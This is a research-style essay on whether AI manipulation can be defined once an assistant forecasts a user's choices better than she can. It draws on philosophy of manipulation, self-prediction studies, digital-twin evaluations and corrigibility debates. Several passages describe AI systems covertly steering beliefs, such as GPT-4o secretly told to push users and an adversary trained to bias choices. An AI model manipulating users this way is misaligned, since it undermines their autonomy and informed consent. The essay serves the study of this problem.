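# Can non-manipulation be defined when an assistant predicts its user better than the user does?

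## What manipulation is, and the case that tests its definitions

Manipulation is, roughly, getting other people to believe, want or do something without forcing them and without relying on good reasons. Calling something manipulation is usually a criticism. Medical ethicists worry about manipulation because it seems to undermine a patient's consent, and political theorists have a similar worry about voters. People have long argued over whether advertisers manipulate their customers. Much of the recent discussion is about "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards better decisions, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria.

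AI assistants are a new kind of influencer. They are language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to write replies, and people ask them for advice on money, health and work. Human manipulators mostly have a rough idea of how the other person will react, and a salesman often guesses wrong. An assistant that has read years of someone's messages might forecast that person's choices more accurately than the person can, and might also forecast how each possible answer would change them. Philosophers and lawyers defined manipulation with influencers like the salesman in mind. The question is whether any of their definitions still describes something an assistant could avoid once its forecasts are this good.

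### Coercion, rational persuasion and what lies between

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the subject with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing, and Irving wants her to do another but has failed to convince her with reasons. The article lists ten tactics he might try next, including charm, nagging and threatening to sulk. Two of the ten are enough to show the borders of manipulation. Irving might make Tonya feel guilty about her plan, or he might play up the advantages of his preference and play down those of hers.

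The second tactic can mislead someone using only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane and so talks about real, recent plane crashes. The friend comes away with a false impression of the danger.

Neither tactic is coercion, which works by changing a person's options. The threat "sign this or lose your job" leaves only one course that a sensible person could take, and the victim who takes it may be reasoning perfectly well. Tonya can still carry out her plan after the guilt trip, and the friend can still board the plane, but Irving and the teller of crash stories have interfered with how they decide.

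Neither tactic is rational persuasion, which means influencing people by offering reasons they can weigh and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The crash stories would not survive it, since a friend who looked up the number of safe flights would probably get on the plane. Undeserved guilt also gives Tonya no reason to change her mind.

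Plenty of harmless influence lies between these two borders, alongside manipulation. Someone who dresses up for an interview hopes to make a better impression than one good suit justifies, and a graphic picture on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both cases as non-rational influence that few people would call manipulative. A definition therefore has to distinguish manipulation from the other kinds of influence in this middle region.

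Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or behaviour, which makes manipulation a kind of persuasion. In this report, "influence" means any effect of one party's words or acts on what another believes, wants or does, and manipulation and rational persuasion are both kinds of influence. In *Manipulation in Politics*, the philosopher Noggle (2021) distinguishes psychological manipulation from situational manipulation. A party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour manipulates the situation and need not change anyone's mind. An assistant that only answers questions can act only through words, so psychological manipulation is the relevant kind.

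### What manipulation is, as opposed to when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). In its example, an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where a bomb is. Most people would say that the interrogator manipulates the prisoner and is right to do so, which suggests that identifying an influence as manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. The subject here is the identification question.

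The philosopher Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, which would be one way to try to settle both questions at once. He says moral argument should start from facts about a situation that give reasons for condemning it, and a word that already implies condemnation cannot supply those facts. The definition also creates a practical problem for anyone who trains a model. If a reply is manipulative only when it is wrong, whoever labels replies must decide which ones are wrong before applying the label, even though the label was meant to help them decide.

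Sophie Gibert, another philosopher, doubts that the moral questions need a definition at all. She thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some independent right, so we can ask about that right directly. That may be correct as moral theory, but it is less help to a developer, who needs some rule, even a rough one, for telling manipulative replies from others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation.

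### Three accounts and a continuing disagreement

Three accounts of manipulation matter most for an assistant. In the bypassing account, manipulation goes around the target's reasoning or damages it. In the hidden-influence account, manipulation works in a way that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In the information-asymmetry account, the influencer manipulates the target by exploiting something the influencer knows and the target does not.

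Philosophers have not agreed on any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the main theories under bypassing, trickery and pressure, and adds hybrids and views on which no definition is possible. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is connected to features such as deceptiveness and pressure, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book treats it as a cluster concept, in which influences resemble the clear cases more or less closely and no sharp line separates manipulation from the rest. If Ackerman and Cohen are right, every definition will misclassify something, but a definition that gets the clear cases right could still be useful.

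People who work on AI safety disagree at least as much, and the definitions they choose affect what they measure. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding. This is close to the hidden-influence account, though the report calls the line between manipulation and rational persuasion "contentious" in practice. Akbulut and colleagues give a bypassing account. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, and they count it as harmful in itself whether or not it works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, combines several ideas, saying that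 manipulation exploits vulnerabilities in judgment, often operates covertly, and may bypass deliberate scrutiny.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) puts persuasion and manipulation in one category and counts a significant shift of opinion as success at either. In its experiment on reversing attitudes, six models had success rates between 82% and 99%. These rates don't measure how much of the change in opinion came from good arguments.

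The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, covers techniques that people do not consciously notice and techniques that they notice but cannot resist. It ties the prohibition to significant harm, whether or not anyone intended that harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not define "purposefully manipulative techniques", so the Commission's guidelines explain the term by referring to cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities and situational factors that make people easier to influence. The same analysis notes that European consumer law assesses a practice by its effect on an average consumer, a test that may not help when a system writes its message for a single person. This difficulty matters for an assistant with a detailed model of one user.

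### Forecasting a choice better than the chooser

Out-prediction is a hard case for all these definitions. It occurs when an assistant's forecasts of a user's choices are reliably more accurate than the user's own. The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. Before each of a series of yes-or-no choices, a forecaster states a probability p that the answer will be yes. Afterwards, the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences between p and the outcome, so lower is better and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

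Suppose a user says 50% every time. The difference is always 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the user's score is 0.25 whatever happens. Now suppose an assistant forecasts the same choices, says either 90% or 10% each time, and leans the right way nine times in ten. On those nine occasions it misses by 0.1, for a square of 0.01. On the tenth it misses by 0.9, for a square of 0.81. Its score is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

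A user with some self-knowledge would score better than 0.25. One who is 70% confident in each prediction and right seven times in ten scores 0.21, still well behind the assistant's 0.09. (A forecaster who is right with frequency q and states exactly that confidence scores q(1 − q).) "Reliably" in the definition means that the lead holds up over many choices, since anyone can be ahead over a few choices by luck.

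These are plain forecasts of what the user will choose if the assistant says nothing more. A conditional forecast predicts what the user will choose if the assistant sends a given message. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. An assistant might know from long experience that a user always turns down jobs abroad, but have no idea what would change that. A marketing department may know that one wording sells more than another without being able to predict what any particular customer will do.

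Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. The assistant can send only one of the messages it considers, so nobody can observe whether its forecasts for the others were right. To check them, a researcher would have to assign messages at random over many similar occasions and compare the results with the forecasts.

### Mara's question

Mara, whose father is ageing, has a job offer in another city and asks her assistant whether to take it. The assistant could answer in several ways, and it has predicted how she would respond to each.

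| What the assistant does | Forecast that Mara accepts |
|---|---|
| Opens with the salary | 80% |
| Opens with her ageing father | 30% |
| Gives a plain table of the considerations | 55% |
| Says nothing | 50% |

Every version is true. The last row is the plain forecast, and the other three are conditional. The plain forecast is no better than a coin flip, even if the assistant generally predicts Mara's decisions much better than she does. Its advantage in this conversation comes from the conditional forecasts. If they are accurate, then among a hundred people in Mara's position, eighty would accept after the salary opening and thirty after the opening about the father, so for at least fifty of them the choice of opening determines what they decide. Mara may not realize that the order of paragraphs could matter so much.

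The example doesn't specify which decision would be better for Mara, and she might flourish in either city. That puts the case outside any definition that requires significant harm, as the one in European law does, because there may be none. A measure of opinion shift is too broad, because it registers both strong openings whether or not Mara's opinion shifted for a good reason. The example also leaves open why the assistant would choose one opening over another. It might lead with salary because Mara's message was mostly about money, or because it aims to get her to accept, and the words on her screen would be the same.

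### What an account has to do

Each account of manipulation faces the same tests. First, it must still classify some of the assistant's possible answers as manipulative and others as not. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulative, and point out that it would rule out, for example, a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a system is useful only because it changes what students believe. A definition can also be too narrow. If manipulation required a false statement, none of the answers to Mara would count as manipulative, and neither would the crash stories.

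A second test is whether a definition classifies the same answer the same way when the assistant's forecasts improve. Two versions of the assistant might give Mara the same answer for the same reason, though the older one had only a vague sense of its effect and the newer one has the 80% figure. A definition that calls only the newer version's answer manipulative treats accuracy itself as the offence, and a developer could comply only by keeping the assistant ignorant. Knowledge does often change what a person has done, as when a host serves peanuts to a guest he knows is allergic. The test therefore allows the classification to change if better forecasts lead the assistant to choose its words differently or for a different purpose, but not if only the accuracy has changed.

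The remaining practical test is whether people can apply the account while training a model and check the result afterwards. A model in training produces far more replies than anyone could try out on people, and experiments on human reactions are slow and expensive. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants to study a single model. An account that depends on how the user eventually reacts therefore needs a stand-in that is available sooner. Features of the reply are available at once, but an account based only on them cannot separate the two motives for opening with salary.

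Manipulation is also hard to check for. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone who monitors a model for manipulative outputs must first define manipulation and must also have access to the outputs. Carroll and colleagues warn that merely asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may incline them to say yes, and they find no agreed method for establishing what an AI system intends. An auditor with the transcript of Mara's conversation can read the answer she received but not the model's forecasts for the answers she never saw, and the model may never have written those forecasts down as numbers.

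## How well people and machines predict a person's choices

An assistant could predict a user's choices better than she does even if its predictions are not very good, because she may know little about her own habits. Since at least Osberg and Shrauger's *Self-Prediction* (1986), psychologists have measured how well people predict their own behavior, mostly by asking them what they will do and later checking what they did.

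### How well people forecast themselves

People overestimate how often they will do things they would be proud of. Dunning's review *The paradox of knowing* (2013), which draws largely on his own laboratory's work, gives three examples involving students.

| Act | Students' forecast for themselves | Forecast for their peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
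| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

If 90 of every 100 students say they will vote and 61 do, at least 29 of their predictions are wrong. Peers in the voting study predicted whether other students would vote after reading a few facts about them, such as their interest in the election. The peers overestimated overall turnout by only 6 percentage points.

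In another voting study, however, peers who knew five facts about the students were about as good as the students themselves at telling voters from non-voters. Dunning reports a correlation between forecasts and behaviour of 0.48 for the peers and 0.51 for the students, where 0 means the forecasts carry no information about who will vote and 1 means they line up perfectly. The peers' advantage was that they weren't too optimistic overall. Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, report the same pattern for future achievement. People predicting themselves gave too much weight to what they were aiming for, while peers relied on what the person had achieved before.

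Students as a group could have removed most of the error by lowering their estimates by a third, but people seem slow to make this kind of correction. *On the psychology of self-prediction* describes three studies that drew people's attention to possible obstacles. The results did not support the idea that people are over-optimistic because they forget about obstacles.

Outsiders who know a person well sometimes do better still. Dunning cites a study in which roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did. But he also notes that children from Spain donated about as many sweets as they had said they would, while British children gave far fewer than they had said. He adds that people know their own doubts and anxieties better than outsiders do.

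A brain-scan study is often cited as evidence that a machine can predict people's behavior better than they can. Wolpert (2010) describes it in *Neuroscientists can predict your behavior better than you can*, a press release from the University of California, Los Angeles. Emily Falk, Matthew Lieberman and their collaborators scanned 20 people, mostly students, who did not use sunscreen every day. The participants saw and heard public service announcements about sunscreen, stated their intentions for the coming week, and reported a week later how often they had used it. Activity in one region at the front of the brain correctly predicted whether sunscreen use would increase for about three-quarters of the participants, while their own statements did so for fewer than half.

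The researchers fitted their model to ten people, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this for more than 180,000 ways of dividing the group. This guards against a lucky split, but the study still had only 20 participants. An assistant that only reads text also has no data comparable to a brain scan.

### What machine forecasts have achieved

People often claim that machines already know us better than we know ourselves. *Better than they know themselves* (Razinsky, 2023) collects examples from journalists and technology executives. In an influential early study, *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), software estimated people's personality scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Its estimates were closer to people's own questionnaire answers than their friends' estimates were. Because those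 answers were the standard of accuracy, the study could not show that the software was more accurate than the people themselves.

Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, came closer to predicting behavior. They repeatedly surveyed 104 students about their moods, their situation and what they had done in the past hour, and fitted separate statistical models to each student. They trained the models on the first three-quarters of a student's surveys and tested them on the rest, predicting about four hours ahead. Average accuracy was 77–79% for studying, 82–83% for procrastinating and 87% for feeling lonely.

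These percentages overstate how well the models predict, because always answering no is usually right for a student who is rarely lonely. A better measure is how often the model gives a higher probability to an occasion when the student did something than to one when she did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the averages here ranged from 0.63 to 0.76. The most useful predictors varied greatly from student to student, which is some reason to expect that a long record of one user would help an assistant. Beck and Jackson did not compare the models with the students' own forecasts, and a student with an exam in the morning probably has a good idea whether she will be studying tonight.

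The most detailed simulations of individuals come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. The researchers gave each person's interview and survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, and told it to answer as that person would. They tested it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and withheld the person's answer to whichever question they were testing.

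When given both the interview and the survey, the simulation picked the person's actual answer 72.8% of the time. Always picking the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3%, and a simulation given only demographic facts scored 60.4%. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their first answer 79.5% of the time.

The interview and survey did not improve predictions of choices with money at stake. In five economic games played for real money, the average prediction error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone. The participants' own error from one session to the next was 0.21. This result matters more than the one on attitudes for an assistant that is supposed to forecast choices.

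### Why a person's consistency is not a self-forecast

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% often quoted from an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work is such a ratio, not the share of answers the simulation got right. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced a public dataset for simulating more than 2,000 people, reports a similar figure of 87%.

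If someone's answer changes with her mood rather than her settled views, a simulation shouldn't be marked down for missing the change, so it is reasonable to divide the simulation's accuracy by her own consistency. But the ratio can make a weak forecast look strong. Park and colleagues' newer figures give 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%. By the same calculation, always guessing the most common answer scores 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75%, without using any information about the individual.

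Nor does beating people's consistency mean beating their self-forecasts. Suppose Mara answers yes to some survey question 80% of the time, depending on the day. The chance that two of her answers agree is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A forecaster who knows only Mara's usual answer, and so always predicts yes, is right 80% of the time, which is twelve points higher than her consistency. Mara also knows her usual answer, so if someone asked her to predict her next reply, she would say yes and be as accurate as the forecaster.

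In a fair contest, the user and the assistant would forecast the user's choice at the same moment, and both forecasts would be scored after the user acted. Park and colleagues instead had participants answer the questions twice, without asking them to predict their later answers. The best model still fell short on this easier comparison, reaching 75.2% even after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

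### Digital twins and the difference between people

A "digital twin" is a language model that answers questions in place of one real person, using answers that person has already given. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of these twins, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833.

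The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and a model with only demographic facts scored 0.746. Almost all of the accuracy therefore came from predicting how people in general tend to answer. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans' answers, which measures how well the model distinguishes one person from another, was 0.20 with the full set of answers and about 0.15 with demographics alone.

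Later models have produced similar results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models on 17 tasks and found accuracy between 67.8% and 72.0%, with most correlations on individual questions below 0.30. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, studied how members of each American party think the other side sees them. This topic should have favoured the models because a respondent's party is an obvious clue, but the average correlation was only 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for the later GPT-5.4.

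All of these projects compare a machine's predictions with what people answered or did, and none compares them with people's predictions about themselves. There is evidence that friends and classmates can predict a person's behaviour better than she can, mainly for admirable acts, and one small study found the same for predictions from brain scans. It remains an assumption that an AI assistant can do this too. The assumption is plausible for repeated behaviour, because an assistant that has watched a user skip the gym for a year can discount her optimism just as a classmate would. It is less secure for a rare decision like Mara's, because the assistant has little record to learn from and Mara may have thought about things she never typed.

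### Forecasting the effect of a message

To influence someone, an assistant has to predict what they would do under different conditions, and people seem especially bad at predicting this about themselves. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. Students roughly predicted how much being in a group would reduce other students' willingness to help, but expected it to have no effect on their own. They said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three, and expected the rate among other students to fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of students helped when alone and 23% helped when in a group.

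The same thing happened with a service that monitored people's spending and offered savings tips. People thought it would make almost no difference to whether they kept to a budget themselves, but would make others 17% more likely to succeed. In a random sample of people who received it, the improvement was about 11%. In cases like these, a forecaster who knew nothing personal about people could beat their self-predictions by assuming that they respond as others do.

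Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020) was an early demonstration that a machine can use such forecasts to steer people's choices. They trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple games, then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence the imitation's choices. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options while the adversary decided which choices would be rewarded. Although it had to assign the same number of rewards to both options overall, real players picked the target option about 70% of the time. The adversary worked by timing rewards in a laboratory game, which is very different from choosing words for someone with a job offer.

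Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 people in the US and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and rated the statement again. In some conversations the model had secret instructions to push the person's belief in a particular direction, for harmful or helpful ends, and in some it had a profile of the person.

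The researchers then gave four language models the transcript and the first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Its typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 (the standard deviation of the actual changes) for a forecaster who predicts the average change for everyone.

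Giving the models the person's demographics and personality hardly improved their predictions. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, clearly improved. Existing tools for detecting manipulation did much worse at predicting how far beliefs moved. Of the nine scores Shen and colleagues tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, at 0.137.

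The models can predict influence, but not as well as the assistant in Mara's example. They read the whole conversation before predicting its effect, whereas an assistant choosing between openings has to predict the effect before it sends anything. They also predicted changes in stated beliefs, which don't always lead to changes in action. All four models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so current models may well do better.

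Simulations are better at predicting average effects than individual ones. Wang and colleagues used the *Twin-2K-500* simulations to rerun 12 behavioural experiments. One tested framing, where people respond differently to the same options when the description changes. The framing effect was fairly close in the two groups, at 0.76 standard deviations in humans and 0.94 in their simulated twins. But the twins' answers barely predicted which people would answer above or below the average for those who had read the same description (the correlation was 0.003). The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. A similar assistant might predict that opening with the salary moves most people towards accepting a job, but be unable to predict whether it would move Mara.

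Simulated people may also be too reasonable. Zhang and Ma's vaccine scenario tests whether people prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. About 45% of humans typically refuse the vaccine, but refusal ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% for the five models whose figures they give. A forecaster with this bias would underestimate influence that doesn't work through good reasons, which is what a definition of manipulation most needs to cover. The bias varies between models. In the same study, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7.

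### Whether personalised messages persuade more

Shen and colleagues' review of earlier work shows mixed evidence on whether messages written for a particular person persuade better than general ones. One would expect them to if individual forecasts were already good. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages about products, health and politics could be more persuasive when fitted to people's psychological traits. In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts tested political messages of about 200 words and found mixed gains from targeting, because the general versions already persuaded people. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models given a little demographic information were markedly more persuasive than humans in debates.

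These results may be compatible. A comparison between a model and a human debater cannot by itself separate the effect of the profile from the model's other advantages. Where a general message is already strong, personal details may add little. Profiles may also be the wrong kind of information. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the transcript helped the predictors much more than age or personality did, and an assistant has the transcript even without a profile. For now, there is clearer evidence for worrying about persuasive AI than for worrying about AI that has worked out each user's weak points.

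### Why a predicted choice may not be what someone wants

Even if forecasts become as good as those in Mara's example, they still would not tell the assistant what she wants, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Inversion Problem*. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has controlled the habit by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. It predicts what she will eat very accurately, but she is eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

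Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to the state of mind behind it. Sonar operators similarly work out distances from echoes, which they can do only because they know how sound travels through water. More data on what people do improves forecasts of what they will do next, but inferring what they prefer also requires a theory of impulse, habit and fatigue.

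A real example comes from an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts put posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even though surveyed users said they valued them equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that people scroll through posts almost automatically but think more before adding a friend, so the two sets of data reflect different states of mind.

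An assistant could try to avoid the problem by predicting what Mara would say after a month of calm reflection. That answer is a better target than her next click, but predicting it is still predicting behaviour, and someone has to justify treating it as her real preference. The 80% forecast for the salary opening doesn't show whether she would regret her choice.

### Making up one's mind

There is also a philosophical reason why a better forecast does not settle the matter. If a friend asks Mara whether she will take the job, she will probably think about the salary, the new city and her father, and make up her mind as she answers, rather than review her record with job offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a family of views, called agentialism, that start from this difference between deciding and predicting. Agentialists hold that knowing one's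 own mind is unlike observing someone else's, because people actively form their own beliefs and intentions and are responsible for them.

In a well-known example from Gareth Evans, when you are asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider world politics, not your own mind. Richard Moran argues that we are entitled to answer this way because rational thought would be impossible if we could not assume that our reasons shape our attitudes. McGeer adds that people can be excellent predictors of their own behaviour partly because they can make their predictions come true.

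On this view, Mara is deciding what to do when she says "I'll take it", while the assistant's 80% is a prediction of what she will do. The assistant could be right about her every time and she would still have the authority to decide, just as a perfectly accurate opinion poll does not elect anyone. *Listening to algorithms* (2024) defends agentialism on similar grounds. It compares asking an AI about one's own mind with the use of algorithms in criminal law, where people also feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. Razinsky uses a different argument to reach a related conclusion, that an algorithm's knowledge may outperform a person's and still be of a different kind, because people care about their experiences and keep reinterpreting them.

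The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges a gap in agentialism, because having control over an attitude is not obviously a way of knowing about it. The view is also limited, since people's authority over what they intend does not make them accurate about what they will do. The students who said they would buy a daffodil may have known their intentions well, but about half of them did not buy one. Someone who has broken the same resolution five times has good reason to listen to a forecast of what they will do.

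A harder objection comes from evidence that people misjudge what influenced them. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson presented in 1977, people chose between identical products and said they had chosen on quality, when the products' position had apparently influenced them. Wilson later accepted that this result has limits, and that people do have privileged access to the causes of responses that the conscious self produces. But the order of paragraphs in an answer is a lot like the position of products on a table. Mara might weigh the job sincerely and accept it for reasons she could defend, but she would have turned it down if the assistant had discussed her father first.

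## The argument that a good enough predictor cannot avoid manipulating

Mara's assistant has to put something first in its answer, and what it puts first may decide whether she takes the job. If it knows this, it seems to be making her decision for her whatever it writes. People on LessWrong, an online forum that covers AI safety among other topics, have argued from cases like this that someone who can reliably predict how you will respond to each thing he might tell you cannot avoid manipulating you, because even plain information will move you in a way he knew beforehand. Showing you slides instead of plain text would count as manipulation if he knew you would react differently to the slides.

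The argument has four premises:

1. The assistant knows what choice each possible message will lead to.
2. It must send one of them, and silence counts as a message.
3. To send a message knowing its effect is to choose that effect.
4. To choose another person's decision for her is to manipulate her.

If all four are true, the assistant manipulates Mara whatever it does. No definition could then tell its manipulative answers from the others.

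### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion through an example. "Corrigibility" here roughly means being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. In the example, an ageing billionaire writing his will asks his valet for the family photo albums, to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through all of them, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting that grandnephew's best pictures on top. In this version, the valet can act honestly instead by bringing a representative selection, or by asking what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choosing the photos accordingly.

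Armstrong then supposes that the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress administrative costs, animals or health, or appeal to the billionaire's emotions. Each approach would fit something the billionaire already half believes, so it is no longer clear what a representative selection would represent.

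Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden techniques can't define corrigibility. The list could include threats, tricks and slanted information, but an AI that could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation would not need them. He thinks the definition has to compare where the person ends up with some ideal version of where they should end up. To make that comparison, the AI would have to do most of the work of finding out what people truly value.

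Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, replied that a definition can also depend on what the AI is trying to do. In Shah's example, the valet might steer the billionaire towards administrative costs because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, or because it makes his own job of comparing charities easier. Shah objects only to the second motive, although the valet might give the same advice and foresee the same result in both cases. If Shah is right, knowing the effect of one's words is not the same as choosing it, and the third premise is false.

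### Byrnes's diagnosis: a concept that depends on uncaused choice

Byrnes (2026) makes a deeper version of the argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a false picture of free will and stops making sense to anyone who understands people well enough.

He starts from our habit of treating feelings as properties of things, as when we say that birthdays are exciting. When an animal or a person keeps surprising us, unpredictability likewise seems to be part of what they are, rather than a result of how little we know. When we can predict the result of someone's actions but not the details, we say that they want that result. For example, we can't predict each movement of a man reaching for his coffee, but we expect him to end up drinking it, so we say that he wants it. We also apply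 this picture to ourselves, and imagine an inner self whose wants start our actions and have no causes of their own.

A complete explanation of why someone made a choice then makes the choice seem unfree, and a partial explanation makes it seem partly unfree. For example, Byrnes says he might see himself as somewhat "puppeteered" by the hormone his empty stomach releases.

On this account, we call people manipulated when we trace their action back to somebody else's free will instead of their own. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the act seems to begin with Bob. We also tend to call an influence "counsel" when we approve of it and "manipulation" when we don't.

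A very good predictor can trace Mara's decision to her upbringing, her father's health and the order of the paragraphs she read, without ever reaching a starting point that has no cause. Byrnes therefore thinks that the better you can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether she is exercising her agency or you are manipulating her. A person balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether he is letting the rocks be themselves, and Byrnes suspects that increasingly capable AI will come to see people in a similar way.

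This worries him because developers might try to train an AI to dislike manipulating people. He compares the problem to the way the moon seems to follow him at night. He could keep that impression and still plot lunar trajectories for NASA, because he would use a different model of the moon at work. An AI might likewise keep a naive idea of manipulation but plan with an accurate model of people, in which that idea has no place. He guesses that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for alignment. But he is writing about a hypothetical AI that works somewhat like a human brain, and he declines to comment on language models.

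### Can one describe manipulation without free will?

Several commenters on the post thought he had given up too much. One described manipulation without referring to free will. In that description, A and H each have preferences, and A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs. H then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. Another commenter made a similar point about wanting. Engineers say that a thermostat controls for a temperature because it pushes the actual temperature towards the target, and they don't have to suppose that the thermostat is an uncaused cause.

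Byrnes answered that even if a particular example doesn't mention free will, a lifetime of thinking in those terms still influences the concept of manipulation. He accepted that well-defined notions can overlap with the everyday one. He had mainly wanted readers to stop assuming that manipulation must have a precise definition, though they can assume that a sock has one.

That is a more modest claim, and the description in terms of A and H counts against the stronger one. The description still applies as A gets better at predicting H. If anything, it applies more clearly, because A can be more certain of producing the false belief. This fits the way people usually talk about manipulators. Iago manipulates Othello so well because he understands him, and a theatregoer who knows the play by heart can predict everything Othello will do and still see that Iago is manipulating him.

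The description does not settle Mara's case, though, because everything the assistant might tell her is true, and neither strong opening has to leave her with a false belief about the job. The commenter has shown that one clear kind of manipulation, deception in the deceiver's interest, can be defined without relying on free will, but the harder cases need more than that definition.

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether people think prediction threatens free will by asking them to imagine brain scanners that predict every decision perfectly. Most participants said that the people in the story still had free will and were responsible for what they did, except when the technology also allowed manipulation. This looks like evidence against Byrnes, whose account implies that a perfect prediction should feel like a complete loss of freedom.

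Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that participants had not really accepted the story. They gave the same two scenarios to new participants and analysed 102 responses. In one scenario, neuroscientists predict from brain activity that a woman called Jill will vote for a certain candidate. In the other, they manipulate her into voting for someone else. Of those who read about prediction, 94% said she chose freely, while everyone who read about manipulation said she did not.

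But among participants who called the predicted vote free, 69% said Jill could have voted differently after the brain activity had occurred. That contradicts the story, in which the activity predicts her vote with certainty. Across this and two similar questions, 60% gave the contradictory answer every time, compared with the 12.5% expected from random answers. Many participants seem to have called Jill free because they assumed the prediction could fail, much as Byrnes would expect.

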